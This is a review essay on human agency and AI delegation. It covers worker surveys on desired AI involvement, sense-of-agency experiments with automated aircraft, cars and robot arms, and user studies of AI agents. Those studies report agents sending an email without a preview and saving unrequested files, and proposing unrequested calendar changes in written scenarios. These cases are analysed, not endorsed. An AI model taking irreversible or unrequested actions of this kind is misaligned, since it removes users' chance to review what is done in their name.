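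The gap between workers' and experts' choices varies a lot by occupation. Travel agents most often chose H2, while experts chose H1. Financial examiners, who check whether banks and other firms obey the law, most often chose H4, while experts chose H1. Aerospace engineers most often chose H3, which is lower than the experts' H5. Equal partnership (H3) was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

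### Misjudgement or preference

Workers might want more involvement than experts think necessary because they underestimate AI, a mistake that better information could correct. Or they might want it because they value being involved, which is not a mistake, since a person can know that an agent would do the job well and still prefer to take part.

The wording of the survey favours the first reading. It asked workers "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. That is a question of fact, which they could get wrong, rather than a question about how much collaboration they would like. Shao and colleagues nevertheless treat the answers as the level of collaboration workers want. The reasons workers could tick also mixed the two ideas. One was that the task requires specific knowledge, and another was that it involves high-stakes decisions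 "which I would like to control".

In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI at work. Among these, 45% did not trust its accuracy or ability, 23% feared that it would replace them and 16% felt that it lacked human qualities. Workers who fear replacement have a reason to insist that their jobs need them, whatever they believe. The researchers acknowledge that worries about job security may have kept some people from answering honestly.

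The experts' ratings should not be treated as the correct answer, though. The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nearly half were doctoral students, who know what language models can do but have probably never worked as financial examiners. A financial examiner who rates her work three levels higher than the experts do may be thinking of parts of the job that a one-line description leaves out.

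The expert ratings also date from early 2025, when the experts rated mathematicians' work mostly H5, which they would be unlikely to do today. If experts have since moved many tasks down the scale and workers haven't, the gap is now wider than 47.5%. But workers who have used agents since then may have changed their ratings too.

Shao and colleagues calculated that the task accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's wish for automation, after allowing for differences in background and attitudes. Two people rating the same task disagreed almost as much as two people rating different tasks. The calculation did not cover the Human Agency Scale, but it suggests that a task's level on that scale may not represent a whole profession's view.

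The gap probably has two parts. To separate them, researchers would have to ask how much a person must be involved to get a good result, and how much she would want to be involved if the result were equally good without her. Tests could show that an answer to the first question is wrong, but people can be wrong about the second only by mispredicting what they will enjoy or resent.

Even a legitimate preference may burden other people. The tenant who insists on rewriting a perfectly good letter loses only ten minutes of her own evening, but if a medical transcriptionist insists on retyping notes that a machine has transcribed correctly, a patient may wait longer for treatment. The transcriptionist's preference still counts, but it has to be weighed against the patient's interest, so it matters a great deal whether she is right that the notes need her attention.

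### Keeping a task for its own sake

Both surveys suggest that people hold on to tasks they value doing. Workers tended to want less automation for tasks they enjoyed more, with a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. Fear of job loss had a slightly weaker correlation with wanting automation, at −0.22. The experts' view of whether AI could do a task was only weakly related to whether workers wanted it to (0.17).

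The tasks at the bottom of the workers' list support this. Editors did not want an AI to write stories and articles, and graphic designers did not want it to create their designs. One art director wanted AI to help with repetitive work but "No content creation". Scheduling appointments with clients, which tax preparers wanted to hand over, was at the top of the list with the highest possible score.

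Tracing lost baggage, as rated by airline ticket agents and similar staff, ranked joint last of all 844 tasks. It was also one of five travel scenarios in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, where travel was the area people were most willing to hand over. The contrast is only suggestive, because at most ten ticket agents rated the task and travel's high score covers all five scenarios. Tracing a suitcase is a nuisance for a passenger, but it may be one of the more satisfying parts of an agent's day, or a reason the airline still employs her. People's willingness to hand over a task may depend as much on what it does for them as on the task itself.

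In the 2026 survey, going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" about losing fulfilment lowers the predicted score by about 0.3, while going from no trust to complete trust raises it by about 1.9. The survey may understate the effect of this worry because it asked whether one's life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Someone can enjoy cooking on Sundays without believing that her life would be duller if a machine could do it. The estimate is also an average over all nine areas, and the researchers did not test whether it differed between them, so the worry could matter a lot for writing stories and not at all for sorting receipts.

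In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI is likely to reach the tasks people find meaningful. They asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on whether the task gave them freedom to decide how to do it, made them happy or helped them build relationships. They then extended the ratings to about 10,000 tasks by having a language model, GPT-4o, simulate workers. Finally, they used patents to estimate which tasks AI is likely to affect and compared these with tasks it is less likely to affect.

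Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with freedom and happiness. The less exposed tasks depended on emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships. This counts against the hope that AI will take the drudgery and leave people the enjoyable work. The more exposed tasks also seemed to demand more creativity, but that result disappeared when the researchers used only human ratings, while the findings on freedom and happiness held up. The differences were small, however, as the researchers counted any above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A patent also shows only that someone has worked on a technology, and employers may not have bought it.

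Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what kind of AI system they would build for these tasks. Developers leaned towards strict and determined systems, while workers preferred tolerant and flexible ones. The gap was wide in education and social services, where exceptions are common. A teacher who wants to accept a late essay without penalty has less control over her work if the software enforces the deadline. But both groups wanted a system that people could challenge.

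An approval prompt won't make up for losing a task people enjoy. A designer who spends all day approving layouts has authority over each one, but she has lost the part of the job that made her choose it. Ranjit and colleagues suggest letting workers mark stages of a job with a note such as "I want to do this part myself", which would limit the AI to suggestions or feedback at those stages. They haven't tested whether this keeps the work enjoyable, and it would help only if the worker, not her employer, decides which stages to mark.

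## How automation weakens the feeling of control

A designer who approves an AI's layouts all day may not feel that they are her own work. Psychologists and engineers have studied the feeling of control with simulated aircraft, cars and robot arms. In most of their experiments, people felt less in control as a machine took over more of the task. The exceptions suggest which parts of a task the feeling depends on.

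### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. As Moore describes it, a person's motor system turns her goal into a command to her muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what she is about to see, hear and feel. Her brain then compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, she feels that she caused the event, and if they don't, the feeling weakens.

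*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews studies in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When experimenters made the virtual hand move at an angle to the participants' own, participants more often attributed the movement to someone else.

The model explains control of a steering wheel better than control of an AI agent. From the command it sends to her muscles, the tenant's brain can predict the click of a Send button, but not how an agent will word the letter. Moore and others have proposed a broader account, cue integration, in which the brain combines several kinds of evidence about who caused an event and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The match between prediction and effect is one cue, and how well the task went is another. These cues can mislead. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the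 sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) reports that people felt more control over a circle that stopped by itself if it flashed when they pressed a key.

The ease of choosing an action is also a cue to control. Chambon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, another one flashed too briefly for them to notice. When the two arrows pointed the same way, people responded faster and felt more control over the colour that followed, although they were no better at predicting it. In a later version, the researchers changed the timing so that matching hidden arrows slowed people down. People still felt more control after them, so they can't have been judging their control by their speed. An easy choice seems to have added to the feeling of control before the colour appeared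 and could be compared with a prediction.

The hidden arrows made people feel more in control without giving them any more influence over the colours. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* also found that the real relation between action and result was the most important cue, ahead of the ease of choosing. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that the feeling depends only on whether the result matches what the person wanted, not on whether they predicted it. If that is right, the tenant could feel some agency over a letter she would never have predicted, as long as it achieved what she wanted.

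These accounts lead to different expectations about automation. If the feeling of control depends only on the match between prediction and effect, a machine could make every decision without weakening the feeling, as long as pressing the button did what the person expected. If it also depends on choosing, the person should lose some of that feeling as soon as the machine chooses for them.

### Measuring the feeling with a clock

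People may say they felt in control because they think it is the expected answer. Intentional binding avoids this problem by asking them only about time:

binding = actual interval − judged interval

In an invented example, a volunteer presses a key and hears a tone 600 milliseconds (ms) later. She judges the delay to be 520 ms, so her binding, the actual delay minus the judged one, is 80 ms. When a computer presses the key for her, with the same delay before the tone, she judges the delay to be 610 ms, so her binding is −10 ms. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so neither number means much alone. The 90 ms difference between them is evidence that she had a stronger sense of agency when she pressed the key herself.

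Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure to study how the feeling of control changes as a computer takes over a task in stages. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated plane follow its route across a screen. When another aircraft blocked the way, the computer marked it with a red circle. The person or the computer then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

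| Arrangement | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed nine trials under each arrangement, three at each delay, with the arrangements in random order. After every trial, they judged the time between engagement and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

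With each stage that the computer took over, participants judged the intervals to be longer, meaning that binding weakened, and gave lower ratings of causation. For each participant, the researchers correlated the judged intervals with the ratings across the four arrangements. The average correlation was −0.84, so longer judged intervals went with lower ratings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each correlation uses only four data points and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

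The most revealing comparison is between full operator control and automatic decision. In both, the person turned the wheel and pressed the button, and the same light and sound followed. The only difference was that the computer chose the heading under automatic decision. Yet people then judged the interval after their button press to be longer and felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. This is hard to explain if the feeling of control depends only on whether a button does what one expects. Automatic decision also resembles the case of the tenant whose agent leaves her only the Send button to press.

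Other experiments support the idea that choice matters. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) cites one in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. In another, people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Delegation may therefore somewhat weaken the feeling even when the helper obeys.

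The result for full automation is harder to interpret. Participants had no button to press, so they judged the interval starting from the light and sound. People know when their own keypress is coming, but participants had to wait for the computer's signal, which may explain part of the last increase in judged time. The causation rating is also partly factual, because someone who only watched did not cause the manoeuvre and should say so.

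At the shortest delay, 750 ms, automation did not reliably change the judged intervals. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs only within a range of delays that suits the task, but they proposed this after seeing the data. The study also provides limited evidence about pilots, because it had only thirteen participants, none with flying experience, and each gave one rating per arrangement.

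### When the machine picks the moment

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, run online with 180 people in three groups. In one group, people pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. In another, they pressed the key after an alert from the computer. In the third, the computer triggered the tone. Everyone then reproduced the delay before the tone by pressing the space bar twice.

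Average binding was 29 ms for people who chose their own moment, −31 ms for those who waited for an alert and −84 ms for those who only watched. A negative figure means that people overestimated the delay on average. The differences between these averages are small compared with the errors in individual answers, which were typically several hundred milliseconds in either direction.

During the task, participants also had to remember two or eight letters. The extra load reliably reduced binding only among those who acted on an alert, from about −2 ms to −61 ms. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that people keep a "residual" sense of agency when a machine prompts them to act, but that mental load weakens it.

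Approval prompts also appear at times the user doesn't choose, often while she is busy with something else. If the finding carries over, a distracted user will feel less responsible for what she approves. But she must at least decide whether to approve, whereas participants responding to the alert decided only when to press the key.

Zanatto and colleagues also recommend that a system alert users about two seconds before they have to act. Their experiment doesn't support this advice, because they varied the delay between the keypress and the tone, not between the alert and the keypress.

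### A challenge to the clock

All this evidence from timing assumes that binding measures the sense of agency. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, give a good reason to doubt that it does so reliably when the partner is a machine. They recruited 46 students, who each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen and used it to press one of two virtual buttons. Each press sounded a tone after 300, 500 or 700 ms. Sometimes a student worked alone, sometimes two students shared a cursor and could feel each other pulling, and sometimes a student shared it with a program that picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it.

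At the end, the students rated their agency on a scale from −3 to +3. The averages were 2.57 for working alone, 0.24 for working with another person and −2.24 for working with the program. Binding was about as strong with the program as alone, though it should have been much weaker if it measured the same feeling. The true delays averaged 500 ms, and the 41 students in the analysis judged them, on average, to be about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with a person and 488 ms with the program. Chance could easily explain these differences.

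Binding did track agency within the human pairs. Students who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding, relative to their own solo trials, than students who did not. The partner whose movements led also tended to report more agency. Woolford and Suzuki could not compare binding in this way for the program, because all but two students rated their agency with it as low. Binding might therefore still distinguish people who feel more in control of a machine from those who feel less, but in this experiment it did not reflect the very large difference between acting alone and being pulled along.

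Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what they will sense and when. The program took over the movement, but its pull was smooth and regular. In an earlier experiment by Suzuki and others, people showed the same compression of time when they only watched a virtual copy of their arm press a key.

Predictability could also explain the last step in the aircraft experiment, where participants had to wait for the computer to engage the heading. It explains the earlier steps less convincingly, because participants pressed the button themselves in those. Still, participants' reports are now better evidence than their responses with the clock.

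Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that self-reports of control can be misleading. People who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. This may have affected the ratings in the aircraft simulator, where participants almost certainly noticed whether they were turning the wheel or only watching. One way to avoid this problem is to hide the automation from participants.

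### Help that leaves the feeling intact

The review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama describes a simulator that took over the steering only when the car left the road. Drivers still felt less agency than when they drove unaided, probably because people usually notice when a car corrects them.

In a later experiment, however, automatic braking did not weaken drivers' feeling of control. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, put 19 young men in a driving simulator. In each of 40 trials, another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed. In half of the trials, the system began braking 100 ms later, whereas drivers in pilot tests took about 700 ms to reach the pedal. The researchers did not tell the participants about this help. Participants rated their control over the car's speed just as highly with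 it as without it, above 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also thought they had driven better when the system helped.

The system braked for at most four seconds and did what the drivers were about to do. Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance can preserve the driver's sense of agency if it does what the driver intends. But the drivers may have taken credit for help they didn't know about, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest drop in that sense.

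Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, players steered a dot into a square while the computer ignored keypresses that would have moved the dot the wrong way. Players felt more in control with this help than without it, and another team later found the same effect in players who knew about it.

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) varied the amount of help more finely. Across two experiments, sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while a computer secretly removed part of their error. They felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when they had no help. Their ratings of control fell reliably below the unaided level only when it removed at least 95% of the error.

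The aircraft computer took over a decision, while the one that moved the cursor corrected how people carried out a goal they were still pursuing themselves. This difference may explain why the cursor result seems to contradict the aircraft experiment, where the feeling of control weakened with the very first stage of automation. An agent that fixes the tenant's spelling is like the cursor computer, while one that decides whether she accepts the rent is like the aircraft computer.

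Generative AI can take over both kinds of work. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 Chinese university students were asked to compose 30 seconds of music. Some received only chord suggestions or short continuations, others received phrases to rework, and others had the AI write the entire piece from a prompt. Among students with at least six years of musical training, the sense of agency fell from 5.18 with the least automation to 3.45 with the most, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among students with little training, it fell from 4.96 to 3.92. Perhaps the trained students lost more because they had more decisions to give up.

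In He's experiment, students whose AI wrote the entire piece could make at most one small edit, so they had less actual control as well as a smaller share of the work. The experiment can't show how they would have felt if the AI had written everything and they had been free to change any note.

### Sharing a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied help that people knew about. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. The system blended their command with the robot's own, which pointed straight at the object:

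executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The parameter α set how much the robot controlled the arm's direction, from 0 (the user had full control) to 1 (the robot did). If the user pushes forwards while the robot's command points directly left, the arm moves about 18 degrees left of forwards at α = 0.25 and about 72 degrees left at α = 0.75.

When measuring the sense of agency, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. Ratings fell as α rose. They also tended to be lower when the arm's movement deviated more from the direction of the user's push, as the comparator model predicts. The user and the robot were reaching for the same object, so a shared goal was evidently not enough to preserve the sense of agency. Wen, Kuroki and Asama report a similar contrast with a remote-controlled construction machine. Operators' sense of agency stayed near its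 level under manual control when the assistance blended an ideal path with their own, but fell greatly when the assistance was directed only at the goal.

The arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, and her push also set its speed. So even at α = 1 she had some control, because she could slow the arm down or stop it by letting go, but her sense of agency was low.

More help also produced shorter, more efficient paths. Across 120 attempts, the sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52 with path length, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The level of help affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control made people take longer paths. In some attempts with a lot of help, the path was close to ideal and the user's rating was still above neutral.

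In another part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. In 54% of attempts their average setting was at or near 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of attempts participants didn't touch it once they had begun, so the 54% may not reflect a preference for an even split. The researchers did not measure the sense of agency in this part, so it is unclear whether choosing the amount of help makes people feel more in control of the arm.

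### Who directs the machine

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers asked 21 people aged 18 to 34, 18 of them women, to imagine using a household robot. The participants watched a 90-second video of the robot and read descriptions of four ways to run it, but did not use a robot themselves. For each way, they answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about matters such as control, decision-making and responsibility.

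The researchers then estimated how much the ratings fell when the robot acted autonomously, and how much they fell when a third party programmed or operated it. They counted the manufacturer of the fully autonomous robot as a third party.

| How the robot works | Acts autonomously | Who directs it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user drives it remotely | No | User | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations | Yes | User | 2.5 |
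| It is fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it remotely | No | Outside operator | 1.4 |

The model's baseline prediction is 3.37, for the robot that the user drives. Subtracting 0.87 from this baseline for autonomy gives 2.50 for the robot that the user has taught, and subtracting 2.00 from it for a third party gives 1.37 for the robot with a professional operator. The fully autonomous robot has both features, but their effects overlap, so its prediction subtracts both amounts and adds back 0.98, giving 1.48.

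Both robots in the middle of the table act autonomously, but their scores differ by a full point. The scores of the bottom two differ by only about 0.1, although one makes its own movements and the other makes none. In this small sample, the feeling of control depended more on who directed the robot than on how much of the work was automatic.

In every arrangement that involved a third party, the user neither programmed nor drove the robot. The ratings may therefore have fallen because a third party was involved or because the user had no part in directing the robot. The third party seems to have made some difference, since trust in it added 1.25 points and would raise the professionally operated robot's rating to 2.6, about the same as that of the robot the user had taught. Participants also worried about strangers seeing their packages and address.

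According to the descriptions, the user could take over the taught robot with a controller if she disliked what it did, while the fully autonomous robot might start jobs without a command. Some of the one-point difference may come from these details rather than from teaching. Teaching the robot preserved a good part of the feeling of control but not all of it, since 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale.

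If the result holds for AI agents, the tenant could feel much more in control of one agent than another, even if both are equally automated and send letters to her landlord while she is out. One might follow rules she wrote, such as asking for a longer lease whenever the rent goes up, and so carry out a decision she has made. The other might follow its developer's idea of a sensible reply.

It also matters which person checks the tool's work. If a company had its own staff check every letter, the staff might well catch mistakes, but they would control the letter, and the tenant might feel no more in charge than before.

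Yang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the robots for particular jobs. Participants favoured the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. They most often preferred to drive the robot themselves for feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, but some would have let a professional drive it, which one participant compared to "hiring a pet sitter". They overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would drive themselves first for fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, and the fully autonomous one came last. Yet some participants doubted they could drive a robot well, and if they were right, the robot that made them feel most in control might not have been the safest one for the child.

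## How users react when an agent acts without asking

Yang and colleagues asked people to imagine a robot, whereas Pochampally and colleagues had people use a working agent that did things they hadn't agreed to. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. They worked with invented documents and a test email account.

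Each student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales and described the most confusing or risky part. The table shows the average ratings on three of these scales, and the stakes and reversibility that the researchers assigned to each task. "Wish for approval" is how much students wanted the agent to ask before acting.

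| Task | Stakes | Reversibility | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
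| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was 0.70 points lower for the email than for the submission check, while the wish for approval was 2.25 points higher, a difference about three times as large. Trust of 3.10 is still slightly above the middle of the scale, so a typical student trusted the agent moderately but badly wanted it to ask before sending the email. The students didn't want to watch the agent more closely, as their ratings of how much supervision it needed did not differ reliably between tasks.

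All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, even though its instructions were to send it. Eighteen wrote that they had wanted a preview. One student acknowledged the instruction but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed the text, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the students had asked for something like level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, but found that they wanted level 5, where it waits for approval. The two requests aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a person who asks an agent to send an email hasn't yet approved its wording.

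The students' unanimity is a little less impressive than it looks. The researchers asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which gave even mildly bothered students a reason to mention the missing preview. The researchers had also written the instruction to send the email, so the students hadn't chosen to delegate that step. Before they started, 15 of the 20 students had said they were worried about security and unintended actions.

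Afterwards, 18 of the students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

### Regret, distrust and surprise

While sorting the students' comments, Pochampally and colleagues noticed delegation regret, which they had not set out to study. Students often praised what the agent had produced but regretted that it had acted. One student thought it risky to let the agent send an email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

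They distinguish this from two more familiar reactions, one of which is distrust after an error. If the agent accepts a rent of $1,900 when the landlord offered $1,800, the tenant has good reason to trust it less, and a more accurate agent would solve her problem.

The other is automation surprise. Sarter and Woods documented it among pilots whose cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected, which left them confused about what it was doing or why. Suppose the tenant lets the agent manage her calendar, and after it answers the landlord, she finds that it has moved her dentist's appointment. She is confused until she reads that the landlord is coming to inspect the flat that morning. The agent made no mistake, but an explanation would have prevented her confusion.

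In delegation regret, a user minds that the agent didn't ask her. For example, a tenant may feel this way when an agent accepts a rent on her behalf, even if she would have accepted the same rent and knows exactly what the agent did. Better accuracy and better explanations wouldn't help.

The definition is clear, but some of what the researchers count as delegation regret doesn't fit it. When the agent planned the schedule, it also saved a file to the student's folder, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file. A short notice would probably have satisfied that student, so the case is closer to automation surprise. In the submission check, students said they would verify the agent's choice before handing in their work, which is ordinary caution about a step nobody had yet taken rather than regret.

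The email is the best example, though students also rated it the least successful task. Some may have trusted the agent less because they thought the email was mediocre, while others may have rated the task lower because the agent sent the email without asking. But all 20 students objected to the missing preview, including the majority who rated the email's content as adequate or good. The study therefore gives good evidence that delegation regret exists, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the whole drop in trust.

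### What triggers the reaction

Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to outsiders than when the stakes are high. Their main evidence is the submission check, which they rated as having the highest stakes of the five tasks because a student could hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment. Students still trusted the agent with it and had little wish to approve what it did.

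The researchers also labelled the submission check irreversible, which is hard to defend. Submitting an assignment may be irreversible, but the agent only identified a file and checked whether anything was missing. The student could open the file, disagree and choose another. The agent's own action also had low stakes, because a bad result required the student to accept the wrong answer and then submit it. The comparison therefore can't show how people react when an agent takes a high-stakes action.

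Other differences between the email and the submission check might also have contributed to the gap. The agent wrote the email in the student's name, whereas in the submission check it gave its own opinion. A professor would have read the email and judged the student by it, and students thought the agent did the email less well. The email also always came second, so it was the first time students saw the agent do anything that reached another person.

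The internship recommendation is a better comparison for the email because the researchers rated both as moderate stakes. Students trusted the agent more with the recommendation (3.95), and their desire to approve it was much weaker (2.50). This suggests that something besides stakes matters, possibly just the difference between advice and action.

The schedule file counts a little against that explanation. Saving a file is an action, and the agent did it without asking, but the wish for approval in that task was only 2.55. The file was private and easy to delete. However, twelve students did not mention being surprised by it, and some may never have noticed it.

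The researchers concede that their design cannot isolate one cause. They claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction to the email. This holds for advice about a high-stakes decision but remains untested for high-stakes actions.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Pochampally and colleagues propose an experiment that independently varies how reversible an agent's action is and how visible it is to outsiders, while keeping the stakes constant. Suppose a tenant's landlord wants to inspect the boiler and asks which day would suit her. The agent chooses Tuesday without consulting her. Each participant would see one of four versions of what the agent does next.

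| | Nobody else sees it | The landlord sees it |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo it | It enters Tuesday in her private calendar | It marks Tuesday on a shared booking page that she can still change |
| She cannot undo it | It enters Tuesday and permanently deletes her list of other free days | It emails the landlord that Tuesday is settled |

She loses an hour or two at worst in every version, so the stakes are about equal. The agent also chooses the same day each time, so its competence can't explain any difference. Participants would then rate how much they trust the agent and how much they want it to ask for approval.

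If irreversibility and visibility matter mostly in combination, the email should provoke more than the sum of their separate effects:

combined effect = (email − deleted list) − (booking page − private calendar)

With invented ratings of 4.6 for the email, 3.1 for the deleted list, 3.0 for the booking page and 2.5 for the private calendar, the combined effect is (4.6 − 3.1) − (3.0 − 2.5) = 1.0. A result near zero would mean that the features' separate effects just add together.

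This design still couldn't show whether either feature matters more than stakes, because the stakes never change. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat all four versions with something like the lease instead of the boiler. They should also have the agent ask first in half of the trials, with the same outcome. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether users were uncomfortable about not being consulted or about software dealing with their landlord at all.

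### Evidence from other studies

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) changes one feature at a time, though only in written scenarios. It mainly tests AI models, but three computer science students also judged whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair of scenarios, the agent either moves an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

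The share of scenarios in which most of the students would let the agent act fell by 10 percentage points when the action was irreversible, and by the same amount when the stakes were higher. With ten usable pairs of scenarios for each feature, that is a net change of one pair, so neither feature clearly mattered more. Visibility to other people had no effect, because a majority would let the agent act in each of those scenarios.

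These results are too coarse to refute the claim about the email. The majority would let the agent act in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, so higher stakes could hardly lower the figure. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, the two versions also differed in some other way, such as whether the task could succeed.

The three students were also surprisingly tolerant of actions that the user hadn't requested. In one scenario, the user asks only for a review of tomorrow's calendar, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. A majority of the students would have allowed the move, as they would have allowed the agent's action in 8 of the 12 cases of this kind. Perhaps people are more relaxed about changes to a stranger's calendar in a written example than about an email just sent under their own name.

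Visibility to outsiders isn't enough to make users reject an unrequested action, judging by *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent that proposed some actions they hadn't requested. Depending on the permission system, 84% to 100% of those asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% to 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Other people would notice either action, and the user couldn't fully undo either one once someone had answered the call or read the post. But the call helps with the trip and reveals little, while the post tells strangers that the user may be away from home.

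Permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which would probably affect nobody else, fell between the two, at 35% to 59%. These people were asked for permission before a simulated action, so their answers show what they would permit rather than how they would feel if the agent acted without asking.

Whether an action fits the task also seems to matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 69% said they were less likely to approve an agent's request to delete files than other requests, and 67% said the same of requests that didn't match the task. One interviewee said that if a deletion was justified, they would rather do it themselves.

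Across the studies, irreversibility affected users' reactions fairly consistently, but no more than stakes did. The effect of visibility seems to depend on who sees the action and what they learn from it. The email to the professor may have been especially sensitive because it was hard to take back, addressed to someone whose opinion mattered, and written in the student's own voice.

### When people want a pause

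In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 Apple employees reacted to a simulated agent while it worked. The participants typed instructions, and a researcher in another room carried them out in a web browser. This let the researchers stage mistakes and risky moments at will. The participants thought the agent was real until they were told at the end.

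Half of the participants looked for holiday accommodation and half shopped online. The supposed agent completed some tasks correctly, got stuck in a loop on others and sometimes chose the wrong dates or warranty. It also took on tasks with consequences, such as paying for a reservation or contacting customer service. Participants could interrupt it at any time, and they described their reactions as they went.

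Participants consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission before doing anything irreversible. One did not want it to make a non-cancellable purchase and told it to "always ask me before you do that". Participants also wanted it to pause before contacting other people. One saw that the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service, found this "a bit scary", and wanted the agent to check first that it was a good time to talk.

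Stakes also mattered to participants. One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger purchases, depending on how much money they were willing to risk. Both actions are payments, and only the amount changes, so the example counts against the idea that stakes are secondary. However, it is one person's prediction about other people.

Some users wanted the agent to pause even when little was at stake. One said they would want it to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, because the process was unfamiliar and the details had to be right. The same person might happily let the agent handle a familiar website. The reason in this case is uncertainty about what the agent is doing, rather than the action being irreversible or visible to others.

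Participants generally agreed that they wouldn't watch an agent's every move in real life. One said that watching would not save "a whole lot of time or energy". They learned nothing from reports of trivial steps, such as clicking the only button on a page. Some preferred to do other work and hear from the agent at the end if the risk was low, the goal was specific or they were confident in the agent. Another participant wanted it to log in, enter the payment details and stop only just before the final click.

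The students wanted almost the same thing from OpenClaw. They were content for the agent to do the preparation and objected only to the last step. A pause there interrupts the user once, while a pause at every step would remove much of the reason for delegating.

People can misjudge which tasks an agent can handle unchecked. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants expected fewer confirmations for tasks they considered simple, then got frustrated when the agent made mistakes on them. It often made mistakes with shopping carts. One participant compared the agent to an employee who hasn't yet earned full trust and whose intermediate steps are worth checking. For this participant, at least, pauses were partly a way to learn whether the agent would need to pause later.

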